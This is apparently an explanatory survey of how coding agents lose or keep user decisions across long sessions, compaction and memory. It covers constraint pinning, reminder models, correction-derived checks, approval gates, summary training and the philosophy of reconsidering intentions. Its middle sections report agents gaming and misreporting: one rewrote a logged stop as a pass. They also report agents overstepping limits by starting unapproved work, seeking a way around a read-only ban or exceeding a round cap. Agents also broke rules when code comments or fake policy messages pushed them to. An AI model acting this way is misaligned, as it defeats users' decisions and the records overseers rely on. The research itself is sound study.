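Old notes can mislead an agent when the facts they record have changed. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 moments when a note in the history correctly recorded a file as unlocked, then announced that the file's lock had been switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 31 times with the notes present and 10 times with them removed. Fresh reasoning reduced the errors with notes from 31 to 21. In all 21 cases, the file's lock had also been switched earlier, and the model seems to have confused the two announcements.

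This doesn't mean that an agent can do without records. In this task, the agent could recompute a lock's state from a few lines of history. But the Pi agent often failed to work out its lost plan again, and reasoning can't recover a user's choice that nothing in the context mentions. Both models and the task were also small.

### Length, competing evidence and missed connections

An agent can write a fixed delay even when Monday's rule against it is still in the prompt. This can happen because the context is long, because other text in it conflicts with the rule, or because the agent doesn't recognize that the rule applies to the edit it is making. Long sessions usually involve all three, so an overall failure rate doesn't separate their effects.

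**Length.** To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to add text that gives the agent nothing to imitate or believe. The repeated token in the investment experiment did this, and it caused little drift. Gamage used neutral tool descriptions for the same purpose. The cloud-computing descriptions had raised the failure rate in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Neutral descriptions of similar length accounted for 38% of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Length alone therefore seems to matter less than content. But Gamage's trials reached only about 35,000 tokens, and many coding sessions run far longer.

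**Competing evidence.** *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a coding agent had a rule in its AGENTS.md file and received 12 requests in a row. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued against the rule. One rule was to save time by relying on a stored login check, while the comments urged the agent to check again before every sensitive operation. With these comments, GPT-5 mini followed the rule at the first step but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth step. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke that rule, but comments about privacy did lead it to break another, which was to pass on users' data without anonymizing it.

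The agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy, although Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned a privacy rule when comments praised more detailed data. Runs with and without comments had the same number of requests, so comparing them shows that the comments mattered. The rise over time is harder to interpret, because the agent had also read more comments as the run went on.

Some of these violations are not clearly mistakes. The strongest comments were worded as mandatory notices from the legal department, effective immediately. An agent could reasonably read one as a newer decision by someone with more authority, though it should still have stopped to ask. A stale comment beside the retry function that reads "TODO: replace with a simple 60-second wait" could have a similar effect on Friday's agent.

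An agent can have the rule and all the relevant facts and still not apply them to what it is about to do. Mouseli and Moayedi gave their models an accurate table of which files were locked, immediately before the command. With the table but no reasoning, Qwen3-8B still targeted a locked file in 32% of its attempts, compared with 49% with neither and 6% with reasoning but no table. In the original eight-turn task, the version that didn't reason committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the history plainly listed the file as locked and its lock had not changed since, so the model only had to recognize that the rule applied.

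A request to tidy the networking code doesn't mention retries or delays, so the agent has a harder time noticing that its three-line replacement uses the fixed delay that the context file forbids. Telling the agent to list the rules that apply to a function before rewriting it would at least prompt it to look for them. Shortening the context would not help if the agent never compared its replacement with those rules.

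## Reminders and checks that hold agents to decisions

An agent may break a rule because compaction removed it from the prompt, or because the agent failed to apply it while it was still there. Keeping the rule in the prompt solves only the first problem. Stronger remedies repeat the rule when it becomes relevant, or inspect what the agent does. Researchers have also tried to make compaction summaries lose less information.

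### Protecting the text of a rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, proposes a method called Constraint Pinning, which exempts rules from compaction. The harness does three things:

1. It copies each rule from the conversation into a separate store.
2. After every compaction, it puts the rules back into the prompt word for word.
3. It checks that the new context still implies them.

Chen tested pinning in the simulated sessions where one compaction had raised violations from 0% to 30%. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in 189 sessions. Pinning added about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

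Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. In 84 sessions, Chen asked them to do something that was allowed but resembled a forbidden action, such as emailing someone inside the company when the rule banned outside recipients. Agents with the pinned rule completed 99% of these requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. Claude Code users can get much the same protection by manually adding a rule to the project's main CLAUDE.md file.

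The method works only for rules stated in a form the harness can quote. If the user had said on Monday, "Another team is rewriting the login code," and assumed the agent would understand that it should not change it, there would be no rule to copy. A compactor like Woolford's, which keeps every user message, would at least preserve the hint.

A false claim of authority can also lead agents to break a pinned rule. When Chen added a recent message disguised as a policy update from the operator, agents broke the rule in 17% of sessions. Labelling the rule as one that no message could override reduced the rate to 10%.

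Chen's requests also openly conflicted with the rules. For example, a user asked the agent to email an outside lawyer. A request to "tidy the networking code" conflicts much less obviously with the rule about retries, so pinning may help less in that case.

### Reminding the agent at the right moment

Storing a decision outside the prompt saves space, but Woolford and Suzuki point out that an agent may never go back to stored material, or may do so at the wrong time. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, therefore have a second model watch the agent and decide when to remind it of something. Before each of the agent's steps, this "memory agent" receives the task, the last eight messages and its own notes. It then works in two phases:

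- **Updating the notes:** It saves facts, such as requirements and file locations, and records what the agent has tried and how that turned out. It also deletes notes that are out of date.
- **Deciding whether to interrupt:** It either writes a short reminder or stays silent. The harness adds any reminder to the agent's next prompt only.

If the notes carried over from Monday, then when the agent opened the retry function on Friday, the memory agent could remind it that the fixed delay had been rejected. In one of the experiments, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary member. The agent paid compensation because of the claim when it had no reminders, but relied on the records when it had them.

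The table shows how many tasks the agents completed on two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench of simulated customer-service conversations.

| Benchmark | Agent | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
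| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Opus's gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to two tasks, which could easily be chance. Sonnet gained more, but the memory agent was always Opus 4.6, so Sonnet was also getting advice from a stronger model. A comparison on τ²-Bench suggests that this advice explains much of the improvement. Sonnet completed 61.2% of tasks with the full system and 60.8% when Opus gave advice without keeping notes.

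The comparison gives little evidence that the timing of reminders matters. When the memory agent had to send a reminder at every step, Sonnet completed 61.5% of tasks. When Sonnet saw all the notes at every step, it completed 58.6%, so choosing what to mention may matter more than timing.

Bad reminders can do harm. Wu and colleagues found that some reminders presented a guess too confidently or raised a needless concern, which led the agent to make extra checks. With an untrained Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent, the working agent's average score fell slightly, from 0.709 to 0.693. Training the memory agent raised that score to 0.734. The method also needs an extra model call at every step.

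### Keeping the plan in code

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent in which ordinary software, not the model, controls the plan. The agent plays puzzle-like video games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model proposes goals and experiments, and the software turns the accepted ones into a list of targets and actions. The model consults this list, called the "commitment store," before it acts.

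Arjmandi then removed the store and measured how often the agent neither took the planned action nor reached the planned target. This abandonment score rose from 0 to 1, the maximum.

The comparison used only three runs of each version on one game, and only two of the three runs without the store produced a score. A bigger problem is that, with the store off, the software still made a plan for comparison but never showed it to the agent. An agent can hardly follow a plan it has not seen, so a score near 1 is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that agents with the store did follow its plan. That does not show the plan was good, since no agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs. Mehta and Datta's agents likewise gained little from having a plan restored.

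### Turning a correction into a check

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to give an agent its user's past corrections as written rules. They built 19 coding tasks from one user's history, with 29 checks for things the user had previously corrected. Six models satisfied an average of 31.6% of the checks with no rules and 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt. When each rule also had explicit criteria and a checker applied those criteria during the task, they averaged 70.1%.

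Their tool, TellOnce, creates such checks from conversation:

1. **Detect a lasting correction.** "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" ends with the task. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule.
2. **Write the rule.** A model records its scope, conditions and exceptions, supports them with the user's exact words, and reconciles the rule with existing ones.
3. **Prepare a check.** Ordinary code can enforce something like a word limit. A rule that needs judgement gets instructions for a language model, including what evidence it must see. TellOnce tries the check on three to nine invented examples. If the check fails and further attempts don't fix it, a clear rule remains as advice only.
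4. **Apply the check in later tasks.** Before a tool call, TellOnce can block the action. After the agent changes a file, it can ask for a correction, and before the agent replies to the user, it can ask for a revision.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a user wants the agent to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed. One such comment is "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections." The check fails if the agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, and passes if the agent only rewords the comment. If the checker doesn't have the old comment, it returns "unknown" and doesn't block anything. A similar rule could protect a comment explaining why the app uses backoff.

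Zhou and colleagues tested the whole process by having simulated users correct agents during one set of tasks, then giving the agents new tasks without further corrections. The ClawArena tasks involve files that change as the agent works, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. The table shows the share of questions on which an agent broke at least one of the user's preferences.

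| Benchmark | Model | No memory | Relevant rules as text | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

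On travel planning, the text accounted for nearly all of the reduction in violations. On ClawArena, the checks lowered violations by a further 15 or 16 percentage points, though many remained. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These results may make TellOnce look more effective than it is, because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, ran the checks and scored the results. Any violation it tends to overlook would escape the checks and also go uncounted in the scores.

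False alarms were uncommon in tests. The generated checks wrongly reported a violation in 1 of 88 cases that had none, and missed 2 of 88 real violations. In a separate test, the language-model checker wrongly flagged 2 of 24 acceptable files. If that rate held, an agent that did nothing wrong would still get about eight false alarms in every hundred of the language-model checks. TellOnce lets the agent appeal a judgement by supplying evidence.

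A bigger limitation is that TellOnce can check few rules. Of 31 correctly specified rules, 19 were impossible to judge reliably from what the checker could observe, and only eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its trial cases. The share of relevant rules that TellOnce selected for a task also fell, from 93% to 80%, as the list grew from 47 rules to 497.

### Approval gates and an audit trail

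TellOnce acts only after a user corrects something. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a workflow in which the user has to approve the design before Claude Code implements it. The agent drafts a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user approves each one before the agent starts the next. A separate reviewer model looks for defects in each document.

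A main agent gives each task to a new helper agent and lists the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with an inventory from the start of the round. If a file has changed that no task declared, the work should stop. For example, if no task listed the login files, any edit to them would be undeclared.

Abdo and Brom examined the logs of nine pieces of work in seven projects. Of 247 file checks, 11 reported an undeclared change:

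- Six came from a cloud-sync program that altered files in the background.
- Three came from changes that the main agent made outside any task, mostly because the authors had asked for them partway through.
- One came from files that a verification command rebuilt and the task list had omitted.
- One came from a helper agent that ran a syntax check on its own initiative and left temporary files behind.

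The work stopped for only four of these, and the sync program caused three of them. Abdo and Brom suggest that comparing files' contents instead of their sizes and dates might avoid some of these false alarms.

The main agent was the weak point, because it both ran the checks and decided how to act on the results. In one case it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to rewrite the entry as a pass. The script changed the wrong line, so the original entry survived. In another case, the agent asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter and took an ambiguous answer as approval. The reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the agent had edited the tasks and started work without asking. The authors later ordered it to restore the figures.

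The audit trail made it possible to reconstruct both episodes, but it was not fully reliable because the main agent wrote the log and recorded some undeclared changes as acceptable. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the gates prevented anything.

Almost all of these controls were instructions to the model. Abdo and Brom think separate software should run the checks and enforce the stops. They cite another study in which agents exceeded limits that existed only in their prompts. One agent reached 67 rounds when its limit was 30.

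### The retry decision as a test

An automated test is a check that runs as ordinary code. This Python test encodes Monday's decision. The function `retry_delay` returns the wait in seconds after a given number of failures.

```python
def test_no_fixed_retry_delay():
    # User's decision: after an outage, phones must not all retry at once.
    # Ask her before changing or deleting this test.
    first = [retry_delay(failures=1) for _ in range(1000)]
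    fourth = [retry_delay(failures=4) for _ in range(1000)]
    assert max(first) > 1.1 * min(first)   # phones wait different times
    assert min(fourth) > 2 * max(first)    # waits grow after more failures
```

The test generates a thousand waits after one failure and a thousand after four. With Monday's code, the first group falls between 42 and 78 seconds and the second between 5.6 and 10.4 minutes, so the test passes. With a fixed delay, every wait is identical and the test fails. When Friday's agent opens the test to find out why it failed, it will see the user's reason.

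The test deliberately leaves out the 30% and the sixteen-minute cap. If it required exactly 30%, a number the agent may have picked alone would look like the user's decision. Leaving out the cap also lets her raise it in March without changing the test.

The test has gaps. It covers one function, so an agent could still give a new upload feature its own fixed delay. It will also keep rejecting a fixed delay after the server team limits retries on Thursday, although the failure would give the agent a reason to ask. An agent that can edit the test can also weaken or delete it. The user can guard against that by requiring her approval for any change to the test file.

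Many decisions don't suit a test of this kind:

- **How to work:** "Show me each change before you commit it" leaves no trace in the finished code. The harness would have to block the commit until she approves it.
- **What to leave alone:** The program may run perfectly after an agent edits the login code. Catching the edit requires a comparison of the files before and after.
- **Matters of judgement:** Whether a comment still explains a workaround is a question for a person or a language model.
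- **Plans that the agent has not carried out:** When the agent working on Pi lost its plan to hook the copy function, it had not yet written any code to test.

### Training models to write better summaries

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models on coding tasks with compaction included. After each compaction, the model continues from its own summary and its last two steps. If it solves the task, the training reinforces its summaries along with its other actions. Li and colleagues don't score the summaries separately because they doubt that a hand-designed measure would identify the details an agent needs.

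After this training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of 200 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 59.8%. Most of that gain did not depend on training the summaries, since a version that left them out of the training signal reached 64.5%. Training the summaries made a bigger difference on Terminal-Bench, where the model solved 26.2% of tasks with it and 21.7% without it.

Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. Summaries from the model trained with compaction averaged 4.00 for preserving requirements and constraints, compared with 3.67 for a model trained without it. The averages for preserving failures and rejected approaches hardly differed, at 3.48 and 3.38. This may be because an agent that forgets a requirement fails the task, while one that forgets a rejected approach often only wastes time. The grades are the closest this study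 comes to measuring fidelity to decisions, but they measure the quality of the summaries, not whether the agent later followed them.

*RECAP* adds a second training signal to task success. It treats a summary as good if the agent goes on to behave as it would have with its full history. After a compaction, the training software takes the agent's next steps and compares the probabilities the model gives each possible token with the summary and with the full history. It measures the difference with a standard quantity called KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match:

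training score = task success − λ × (sum of the KL divergences)

The number λ sets how much the second part counts. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to open the login code. The probability that it opens the code is 1% with the full history, but 40% with a summary that omits the user's rule. If we treat this as a single choice between two options, the divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99), or about 1.2. If the summary had kept the rule and the probability had stayed at 1%, the divergence would be zero.

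This method could penalise the loss of a rule even if breaking it had no effect on the result, which a reward for task success can't do. But the comparison runs only until the next compaction, so losing a rule that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour before then adds nothing to the penalty. The method also treats the agent's behaviour with its full history as correct, although agents sometimes break rules even with their full history.

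The experiments used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Training it with the extra signal, rather than on task success alone, raised its score from 58.2% to 62.8% in web research and from 46.8% to 51.1% in coding. The paper doesn't measure whether the model kept more of its decisions.

### Testing a summary before using it

A harness can also check a summary before relying on it. In *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps working from its full history while another model call writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken about two more steps in web research or four in coding. A judge model then checks whether the summary preserves what the agent was trying to do in those steps and the facts and constraints it relied on. If something is missing or wrong, the system corrects the summary before the agent uses it.

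In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but the summary distorted this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. If it had kept working from its full history, it would have left the second file alone and started testing, which would have exposed the mistake. The same approach might have saved the plan to hook Pi's copy function, because the agent was about to act on it.

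Slipstream improved task accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. It also shortened total running time by up to 39.7%, since the agent no longer had to wait for summaries.

The judge can detect only errors that matter in the next few steps. In coding, 88% of the errors that visibly changed the agent's behaviour did so within three steps, but that is little evidence about rules that only apply later. When the harness compacts the user's session on Wednesday, the agent is about to start on the offline feature. Its next four steps won't involve the login code, so the judge would have no reason to flag the loss of her rule.

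CompactionRL, *RECAP* and Slipstream report their main gains as task success. Salle and colleagues' test of 269 constraints from real sessions measures fidelity more directly. It counts a constraint as preserved if an agent that read only the summary would still follow it, whether or not the constraint is about to come up. A harness could run the same test after each compaction and restore any missing constraints. On Wednesday of the user's session, this could restore the rule about the login code two days before the agent needs it.

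## When a decision should be reopened

The automated test for Monday's retry decision will keep rejecting a fixed delay even after the server team makes one safe on Thursday. An agent that always obeys such checks will keep following decisions that no longer make sense. But if it rethinks every decision it meets, it will get little done and will undo some good ones. Philosophers and AI researchers studied this problem long before language models, because people and robots also have limited time to think.

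### Why limited agents close questions

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents a design for an artificial agent based on Bratman's idea that plans filter out conflicting options. The design adds a "filter override", which lets a conflicting option through if it meets preset conditions, such as a large saving. The agent then compares that option with its plan, and may still keep the plan.

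Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing the picture tube. If it arrives to find that someone has simply turned the contrast down, it should drop the plan, since turning the contrast up is far cheaper. But suppose it finds that the old tube could be repaired. Weighing repair against replacement is complicated, and repair turns out to be only slightly better. Rosie would have done better to skip the comparison, install the new tube and go on to its next job.

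Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in such cases and bold when it carries on. No design can avoid both reconsidering for nothing and missing a worthwhile change. To know in advance that reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent would already need to know the answer, and then it could switch without reconsidering. Adjusting the override to prevent one kind of mistake makes the other more likely.

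In his 1992 paper, Bratman adds that people rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider, since doing so regularly would leave them stuck. They rely on habits, which he judges by their long-run results, including their effect on other people. If you know that a friend seldom drops a lunch plan, you are more willing to arrange your day around lunch with them. A user has a similar reason to want stable decisions from an agent. If she expects it to reopen them overnight, she has to check its work every morning, and she gains less by delegating.

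### Whether sticking to a plan is irrational

Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she would prefer the concert. Buying the ticket anyway looks irrational, because she would be acting on a judgement she would no longer make. Bratman quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who described an intention as "like an interim report". On that view, there is no general reason to act on an intention once the beliefs behind it turn out to be wrong.

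Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time, and that other plans, such as a dinner booking near the theatre, may depend on the original one. If the concert would be only a little better, the gain may not justify rearranging the evening. She is then better off buying the theatre ticket, even though she would have chosen the concert if she were starting from scratch.

That reply doesn't cover cases where switching is plainly worth the trouble. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had accused some moral theorists of "superstitious rule-worship" for justifying rules by their good results but following them even when breaking them would obviously have better results. Bratman accepts a version of this point. When it is obvious to someone that reconsidering is worth the trouble, she must reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement.

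Bratman suspects that the answer may be different for machines. A designer chooses the policy for its long-run results and a separate agent follows it, so she can build in a rule of sticking to plans even in obvious cases, if that works best overall. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that such a rule could benefit people too. In his example, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. Because you can foresee this, you can't sincerely form the intention, and you don't get the money. Someone with a firm policy of carrying out such plans could form it and get paid. Bratman thinks it would be silly for a person to drink, but allows that McClennen's policy might suit some artificial agents.

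Bratman's distinction between designer and agent is less clear for language models, because a model can read the rule it is supposed to follow and produce arguments against it. Kimi K3, for example, acknowledged the ban on editing read-only files and then looked for a way around it.

### Resolutions and temptation

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention that is partly meant to defeat inclinations the person expects to have later. For example, someone who thinks it best to work this evening, but knows that other things will look more attractive by then, resolves now to work. Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat.

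The word "unreasonably" allows for reasonable changes of mind. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, continuing would be stubborn. It also isn't weakness to give up a resolution after coming to believe that it rested on a false premise, unless temptation produced that belief.

Monday's rule against fixed delays works like a resolution, since the shorter code was always going to look attractive to whoever tidied the file. The comparison holds even if agents don't feel temptation. If Friday's agent concludes that the server will cope just after the user has asked it to tidy the code, that conclusion deserves a second look because it suits the agent's task. The server's new limit on retries is better evidence, because another team introduced it for its own reasons and the agent can check that it exists.

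Philosophers disagree about why it is rational to keep a resolution after one's judgement has shifted. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe a conflict between what seems rational given a person's current beliefs and desires and what seems rational given the resolution. Holton answers that resolutions give people reasons not to reconsider. In his later work, he pairs the intention to act with a second intention not to be swayed. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily. A context file has the same problem if it follows a rule with "do not change your mind about this rule", since an agent that argues itself out of the rule can also argue itself out of that instruction.

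*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests that people should instead pay attention to their disagreement with their past judgement. This seems more useful for an agent, because Monday's session had the whole discussion of retries in its context, while Friday's has a short note at best. If Friday's agent disagrees with the note, it should first suspect that it has missed something.

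### Three strengths of commitment

Other researchers tried to define exactly when an agent may drop an intention. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, based their definition on a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it achieves it, knows it is impossible, or finds it no longer relevant. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three kinds of commitment. In the table, φ is what the agent intends to bring about, ◇ means "eventually", and "optional" means in at least one of the futures open to the agent.

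| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has this as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

Suppose the user also decided on Monday that the agent should write the app's offline storage by hand. She rejected an existing library because it drained phones' batteries. If a phone software update then made this impossible, a blindly committed agent would keep trying, while a single-minded one would stop. If the user no longer wanted the app to work offline, the single-minded agent would still carry on, while an open-minded one would drop the goal and stop work.

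But suppose the library's developers fix the battery problem. Handwritten storage is still possible, so a single-minded agent continues with it. An open-minded agent can switch only after it stops treating handwritten storage as a goal, and the definition doesn't specify when it should stop. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that can change its ends but never reconsiders its chosen means. That agent would ignore the improved library too.

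Standing rules fit these definitions even less well, because an agent never finishes following a rule such as "avoid fixed delays". Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent eventually drops every intention, although they note that goals to keep something true could be exceptions.

The closest match is Cohen and Levesque's relativized commitment, in which the agent may also drop a goal when it believes that certain specified conditions hold. "Write the storage by hand unless the library stops draining the battery" is an example. Such a commitment requires someone to have recorded the condition.

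### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

An agent also needs to know how often to check whether such conditions hold. Pollack and Ringuette built a simulation to study this kind of question and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy to depend on the environment.

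In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler Tileworld, in which the agent fills a hole by walking to it. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's effectiveness, its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that they compared a bold agent, which finished its current plan before reconsidering, with a cautious one that reconsidered at every step and others in between. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reopening questions, while the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

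Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), ran similar experiments in which forming a plan took zero, one, two or four time steps. When planning took no time, the cautious agent outperformed the bold one once the rate of change, which ranged from 1 to 80, passed about 28. When each plan took four steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most, because it planned again after every move.

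The reasons behind most software decisions change slowly compared with the time it takes to recheck them. The reason for backoff might hold for years, and checking it could mean reading the server's code or asking another team. These results therefore suggest that a coding agent should rarely reopen such decisions, but should more readily reopen those that depend on fast-changing facts, such as which of two unfinished services to use.

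However, Tileworld leaves out the important risk of replacing a good choice with a bad one. Its agents always pick the closest hole when they deliberate, so the only harm from reconsidering is wasted time. A coding agent can reconsider and get the answer wrong, as the Pi agent often did after losing its plan to hook the copy function.

### Letting the agent choose when to think

A fixed policy works well only if the designer guessed correctly how fast the world would change. Schut and Wooldridge let the agent adjust its policy as it went. They treated deliberation as another action, whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's next action minus the value lost by spending time thinking. The agent deliberates only if that value is positive.

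In Tileworld, they approximated this with a simple rule. The agent keeps heading for its chosen hole if

distance to the hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

For example, when the average distance is ten steps and two new holes have probably appeared, the agent carries on if its hole is less than five steps away and otherwise reconsiders.

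When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both fixed policies at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered more readily as planning took longer, which seems backwards. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning. Their Tileworld rule also has no term for planning time, so slower planning could not make the agent more reluctant to start.

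Cariani criticises the rule because it doesn't account for how many points the holes are worth or how close the new ones are. Any test for reconsidering also has to take much less effort than deliberating, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Cariani therefore proposes that an agent should reopen a decision when an alternative is much better in at least one respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. An agent following this proposal would notice a library whose release notes announce lower battery use, without having to fully compare the library with handwritten storage. Cariani has yet to compare the proposal with other policies in simulations.

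### A worked example

The following calculation is invented, but it includes the cost that Tileworld leaves out. A decision is worth reopening when

pG > C + eL

For the decision to write the offline storage by hand, measured in hours of work, the quantities might be:

- **p**, the chance that the reason for the decision has lapsed: 0.05. The user rejected the library only on Monday, and the agent has heard nothing new about it.
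- **G**, the gain from switching if the reason has lapsed: 20 hours, because the agent and the user would not have to write and test their own storage.
- **C**, the cost of deliberating: 0.5 hours to test the library's battery use.
- **e**, the chance that deliberating leads to a mistaken reversal: 0.1. The test might miss a problem that appears only on older phones.
- **L**, the loss from a mistaken reversal: 8 hours to remove the library again.

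The left side is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 hour, and the right side is 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.3 hours. The decision stands, and the agent starts writing the storage.

Then the agent finds release notes for a new version of the library that mention "reduced background battery use". The notes raise p to 0.3, though they don't prove that the problem is gone. The left side is now 6.0 hours, well above 1.3, so the decision is worth reopening. The break-even point is p = 1.3 ÷ 20, or 6.5%, so even fairly weak evidence about the battery would justify half an hour of testing.

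The calculation assumes that if the reason has lapsed, the test will reveal it. It also keeps e at 0.1, although e should fall as p rises, because a reversal can be mistaken only if the reason still holds. Letting e fall would make the case for reopening slightly stronger.

Other changes can matter more than the evidence. If the agent has already written most of the storage when it sees the release notes, switching might save only 3 hours. The left side is then 0.9, and the decision stands. If two other teams have built features on the handwritten storage and a mistaken switch would waste 80 hours, the right side rises to 8.5, and the decision also stands. An old decision can therefore deserve more protection than a new one, even if the original reason has become less certain, because more work now depends on it.

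An agent that estimated five numbers before every edit would waste more time than it saved. The calculation is more useful for choosing in advance what should make the agent reconsider a decision, which is close to Bratman's idea of judging habits by their long-run results. For the storage decision, that could be any new information about the library's battery use.

### What a recorded reason adds

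That prompt works only if the agent knows that the battery was the problem. Suppose the context file just contains the line "Don't use the storage library". The agent can think of four equally likely reasons: battery use, the licence, the library's size, and its reliability. It then reads that the library has a more permissive licence. If there is now a 30% chance that an objection to the licence would have lapsed, and still a 5% chance for each of the other three reasons, then

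p = (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.11

The left side of the calculation comes to about 2.3 hours, so the agent reopens the decision, even though the licence was never the problem. Similar news about the library's size or reliability would have the same effect. If the reason were on record, p would stay at 0.05 and the agent would keep working.

When the reason for a decision is missing, the agent is also more likely to reverse it by mistake. It might check the licence, find it acceptable and install the library without testing the battery. The agent can't easily tell which facts are new, either. The length of the retry code looks new to an agent that first sees it on Friday, although the user knew about it on Monday.

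Veloso, Pollack and Cox built a related idea into a planning system in 1998. According to Schut and Wooldridge, this "rationale-based monitoring" tracks the features of the world that a plan depends on and treats a change in one of them as a reason to replan. Schut and Wooldridge note that a general method is difficult because the choice of features depends heavily on the task. A recorded reason makes that choice much easier because it already identifies the feature to track. For the storage library, that feature is battery use, and for the fixed delay, it is how the server handles retries.

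Who may make the new decision is a separate question. Cariani distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising it, and an agent working for someone else may be entitled only to reconsider. If half an hour of testing shows that the library no longer drains the battery, the agent has a good reason to ask the user about switching, but it still needs her approval. She may also know things that affect the decision, such as a promise to another team that the storage format will stay the same.

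## Who may change a decision, and what agents do when one has changed

Suppose that on Friday an engineer from the server team writes in the project's chat, "We limit retries now, so you can go back to a fixed delay." The agent now has good evidence that Monday's reason no longer applies, but it may still lack permission to switch, because the engineer didn't make the decision. Even if the user agrees to the change, the old rule may remain in a context file, a memory or a summary, and later sessions may keep following it.

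### Commitments and who can end them

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) gives software agents a way to represent what they owe one another. In a commitment, written C(x, y, G, p), the debtor x has committed to the creditor y to bring about the condition p, and the context group G supplies the norms and settles disputes. On Monday the agent became the debtor, with the user as creditor, her project team as the context group, and the app's use of backoff as the condition.

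Singh defines six operations on a commitment:

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it | In the retry example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Starts the commitment | Usually the debtor | The agent agrees to use backoff |
| Discharge | Satisfies it | The debtor | The agent writes the backoff code |
| Cancel | Revokes it | The debtor, if the group's policies allow | The agent gives up on backoff by itself |
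| Release | Frees the debtor from it | The creditor or the context | The user says a fixed delay is fine |
| Delegate | Replaces the debtor | The new debtor or the context | Friday's session takes over from Monday's |
| Assign | Replaces the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the context | The user hands the app to a colleague |

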